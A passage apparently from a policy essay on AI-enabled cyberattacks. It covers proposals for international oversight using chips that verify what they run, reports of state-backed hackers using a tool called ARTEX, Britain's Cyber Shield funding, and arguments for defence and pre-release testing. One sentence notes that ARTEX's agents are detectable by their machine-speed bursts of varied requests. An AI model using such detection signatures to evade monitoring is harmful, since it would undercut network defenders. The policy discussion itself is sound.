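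An international agreement would address the foreign developers whom national rules miss. Gomes proposes a body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Because inspectors cannot count the copies of a file, Gomes proposes using chips that can prove what they are running and limiting computing for anyone who does not provide that proof. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use are an obvious difficulty. An agreement on testing among the few countries with frontier developers would be simpler. According to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, China's embassy in Washington has called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity, in the same statement that rejected reports that China-linked hackers had used ARTEX to breach US government agencies. Such rules might restrain developers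 but are unlikely to restrain intelligence services, and Microsoft has already found state-backed groups using ARTEX.

Stronger defences work whichever model the attacker uses, and they need no foreign cooperation. Britain has announced £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, an automated national defence system, and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. A pilot that used frontier AI to check government code found hundreds of possible flaws, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. ARTEX is fairly easy to detect because its agents send bursts of varied requests at machine speed, though the NCSC expects that later tools may be harder to detect.

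Defence should come first against hacking, because the autumn's attackers mostly relied on weaknesses that organisations could have fixed without knowing anything about AI. Those repairs will still take years in organisations with old equipment and small budgets, so even a short delay before a more capable model becomes public has some value. Testing before release is much harder to replace for biological weapons, because defences against them are slower to build and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.
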